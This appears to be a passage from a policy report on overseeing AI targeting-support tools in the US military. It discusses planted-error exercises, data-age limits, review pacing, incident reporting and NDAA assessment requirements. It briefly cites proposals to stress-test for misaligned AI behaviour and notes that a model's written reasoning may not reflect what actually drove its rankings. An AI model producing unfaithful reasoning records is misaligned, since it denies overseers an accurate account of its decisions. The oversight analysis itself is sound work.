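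At half an hour per review, this exercise takes 1,000 hours of work, or just over four days for 20 reviewers on 12-hour shifts. It can expose a bad pipeline with much less work than it would take to prove that a pipeline is good. Showing that fewer than one error in 1,000 gets through would require planting about 3,000 errors and catching all of them, as in the earlier calculation for testing new models.

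People may also check more carefully when they know they are in an exercise. Planting errors in live files would avoid this, but an error the organisers failed to remove could kill someone, so the test files should stay on a separate system.

Several researchers have proposed tests that could include planted errors. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) urge commanders to consider the capabilities and limits of people and software as a single system. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to stress-test these systems in realistic simulated "military ranges", including under time pressure. They mainly want to find misaligned AI behaviour, but the same ranges could also test reviewers. The US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises already have much of what such a test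 needs, though their best-known results concern staffing and speed.

### Stops for old information

The platform could block nominations based on evidence that is too old. It would need the original collection dates and report identifiers described earlier, so that staff in a hurry could not make an old record look current by saving it again.

The age limit should depend on how quickly that kind of target changes. If 2% of a certain type of building change use each year, a seven-year-old record has a 13% chance of being wrong (1 − 0.98⁷), while a six-month-old one has about a 1% chance. For a lorry, the limit may need to be minutes. Such a stop would catch old and duplicated evidence, but not a new mistake by an analyst. It would also require new images and people to study them, both of which are scarce in war.

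Aviation authorities publish changes on a 28-day cycle, so aircraft navigation databases have expiry dates, which pilots check before they fly. In targeting, it can be unclear who should check the data. According to ifeng (凤凰网), some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A spokesperson for Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that Palantir did not consider its responsibility.

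### Limits on the pace

The limit on approvals suggested earlier depends on how many targets reviewers can check, so a headquarters could lower it when reviewers leave or start missing planted errors. Air traffic managers similarly delay some aircraft before take-off when the destination airport can't handle them all.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. This implies a limit on the number of targets, though they do not propose a figure. If three stages each need half an hour of review, 20 reviewers working 12-hour shifts can handle 160 targets a day. A force that wanted to strike 1,000 a day would need 125 reviewers. That is still far fewer than the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell, so AI would still save most of the labour.

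Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also give a military reason to adjust staffing and authority. They write that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless the force also changes who decides, who validates and how people oversee the work.

A limit can let a real target escape, and the Pentagon's leaders are wary of anything that causes delay. Lopez quotes Secretary Hegseth promising "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". Planted errors can help settle which checks are worth the delay. If removing one review saves 20 minutes and lets no additional errors through, the commander has a good case for removing it. If twice as many errors get through, the commander can weigh that increase against the time saved.

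### Logs, and staff who learn to satisfy them

A platform can log refusals and overridden warnings as well as review times and sources. Much of the logging is automatic, so the main work is analysing the records. If the typical review falls from 20 minutes to two over three months, for example, that could be a sign of the kind of practical drift that preceded the Black Hawk shootdown.

Staff can also learn to produce good numbers without reviewing files carefully. If the headquarters requires 20 minutes per file, a reviewer can leave a file open that long without reading it. If it expects 5% of nominations to be refused, reviewers can refuse the least important ones. The headquarters should therefore check whether longer reviews catch more planted errors, and it should not rank individuals by their logs.

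Airlines face a similar problem when they analyse recordings of routine flights to find risky habits, such as approaching a runway too fast. Many airlines agree to limit how they use this data to punish pilots, because pilots would otherwise resist the monitoring. An armed force could do the same for ordinary mistakes while still investigating a commander who knowingly overrides a warning.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to keep human-readable records of an AI model's reasoning. These records could help an investigator see which reports the model mentioned, but a model's written explanation may not reflect what produced its ranking. The memo partly addresses this by suggesting that the Pentagon could require suppliers to provide faithful reasoning records and state the limits of what people can interpret.

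### Readiness levels and renewed testing

The Pentagon often rates new technology on a scale of nine readiness levels, from basic principles to a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that an AI system can reach level seven, a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on unfamiliar data. They would add five requirements:

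- The system's behaviour matches commanders' intentions and legal limits.
- Test results justify confidence in it.
- Someone oversees it and its updates throughout its life.
- The data suit the mission.
- The people who will use it have suitable training and procedures.

With this framework, which is still a proposal, assessors would notice when a good model has poor data or untrained users. They would also count how well the system performs with people as part of the evidence. Browne and Bailey accept that testing may require thousands of simulated missions and may delay deployment. But because the framework covers one system at a time, assessors could still miss a database that several systems share.

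A model that passed testing can also become unsafe after an update to another component. CSET recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context staff may use an AI-DSS. It also recommends examining operators before they take part in lethal operations and regularly recertifying whole units. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon run its own tests after buying a model and measure how well people and AI perform together.

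The four-day exercise described above would take too long to repeat for every new model. If the Pentagon received 32 models a year, as in the earlier illustration, the exercises would take reviewers about 133 days. A headquarters could instead run automated tests on every release and repeat the full exercise only when an update changes how the software ranks or summarises targets, or when the headquarters' staff or workload changes substantially.

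Rules that require retesting can also fail, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Regulators require aircraft makers to assess significant design changes. During development, Boeing gave the flight-control software MCAS more power to push the nose down. An international review later found that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Retesting has to cover everything a change affects, including what operators know and how they are likely to respond.

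### Reporting incidents

Pilots, controllers and others in American aviation have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976. NASA does not regulate them, and the regulator gives people who report some protection from penalties. The reports include near misses, which are more common than crashes and can reveal the same weaknesses.

CSET wants each military unit to have a responsible-AI officer who records flaws in the software and mistakes by its users, much as the services already record safety mishaps. A draft provision in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a department-wide reporting programme, protect people who report in good faith and, for some incidents, require the department to confirm a fix is in place before using the system again.

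The draft covers events that caused unintended harm or could have caused significant harm, which is broader than NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response. If software retrieved an old record and someone bombed the food queue, an official might still argue that the officer caused the harm. But the draft also covers a "systemic issue" in an AI system or related component, which could include the shared database.

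The House passed a bill with such a reporting programme on 22 July 2026 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk. By mid-October the Senate version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*), so the programme was still a proposal.

Staff can report only the errors they notice. In the warehouse case, the damage-assessment software recorded the destruction of a rocket store, so staff saw no error to report. The programme would also need information from hospitals, journalists and groups such as Airwars that record civilian deaths.

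Reports must also reach the people who can correct the fault. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, summarising a CNN story, describes a delay in the intelligence review tied to Minab. During such a delay, staff may keep using other records with the same fault.

Armed forces have good reasons to keep targets and software weaknesses secret, but they can give error rates to inspectors and lawmakers with security clearances, and publish totals that do not identify targets. The House draft takes this approach by requiring an unclassified annual report and allowing a classified annex. Secrecy would still make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the department had counted honestly.

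### A civilian-harm team that can halt a strike

The Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm called for specialists to study the civilians around military operations and teams to challenge assumptions about targets. Both could advise commanders, who kept the final decision. The Pentagon cut the programme before the strike on Minab.

A stronger version would let the team put a target on hold until someone obtained a current source. Armed forces already give junior people a similar power in training. On American firing ranges, anyone who sees an unsafe act can call a cease-fire. In targeting, this power seems to exist mainly in written rules rather than in practice.

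The team would be most useful if it reported to someone outside the headquarters and had its own imagery and local information. It could then catch an error that the targeteer, board and lawyer all shared.

Holding a strike on a warehouse for an hour usually does little harm, but holding one on a launcher that long could lead to deaths at the port. The force could exempt from holds any target that is about to fire, and let a commander overrule other holds in writing, with a copy going to a higher headquarters. CNN's sources say commanders overrode warnings before Minab, which is a good reason to make overruling a hold harder than clicking past an alert.

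### The assessment team created by Congress

The US defence act for 2026 gives one team the job of assessing AI across the Pentagon. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), puts the chief digital and AI officer in charge of the team, whose members come from across the department. The Pentagon had to set up the team by 1 June 2026. The team must finish a standard assessment framework by 1 June 2027, and the department must assess all major AI systems by the start of 2028. The team ends in 2030, and another office is to take over its work.

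The framework must cover performance, documentation, testing, security and ethical principles. The law mostly refers to AI models and does not require the team to test models, databases and reviewers together. But the team must match the level of assessment to each use's risk and can add other elements to the framework, so it could require planted-error exercises for targeting.

A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and meets other conditions. Maven easily meets that threshold, but a targeting tool with 40 users at one headquarters would not. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. They also criticise a timetable that is slow compared with the release of new models, and vague terms such as "governance structures".

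Public evidence does not show whether the Pentagon met the June deadline. The law requires it to brief congressional defence committees after each stage, but not to publish the results. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's guide for Pentagon programme managers, presents the 30-day rule for new models alongside the assessment duties in the 2026 act. Managers have to follow that rule now, but the framework may not exist until the middle of 2027. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore want more money for testing in the meantime.

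Lawfare reports that the same act requires intelligence agencies to track the safety and effectiveness of their AI and set testing standards according to risk. These requirements could help with software that produces target intelligence, but they may not cover an old record that a person typed.

The Pentagon also lacks people for this work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts in February. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, says the department had 378 AI uses in February. It recommends that the chief digital and AI officer address staffing needs and define who does what in the forum for resolving responsible-AI problems. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend funding data and evaluation teams at the combatant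 commands, which would put assessors closer to the reviewers and databases they need to test.

Officials may object that rivals will not wait for these assessments. This is a stronger argument against wartime limits and pauses than against preparing beforehand. In peacetime, a force can map its control structure, run planted-error exercises and update old records without delaying any strike. This work would also help it fight, because a missile fired at a food store by mistake cannot be used against a launcher.
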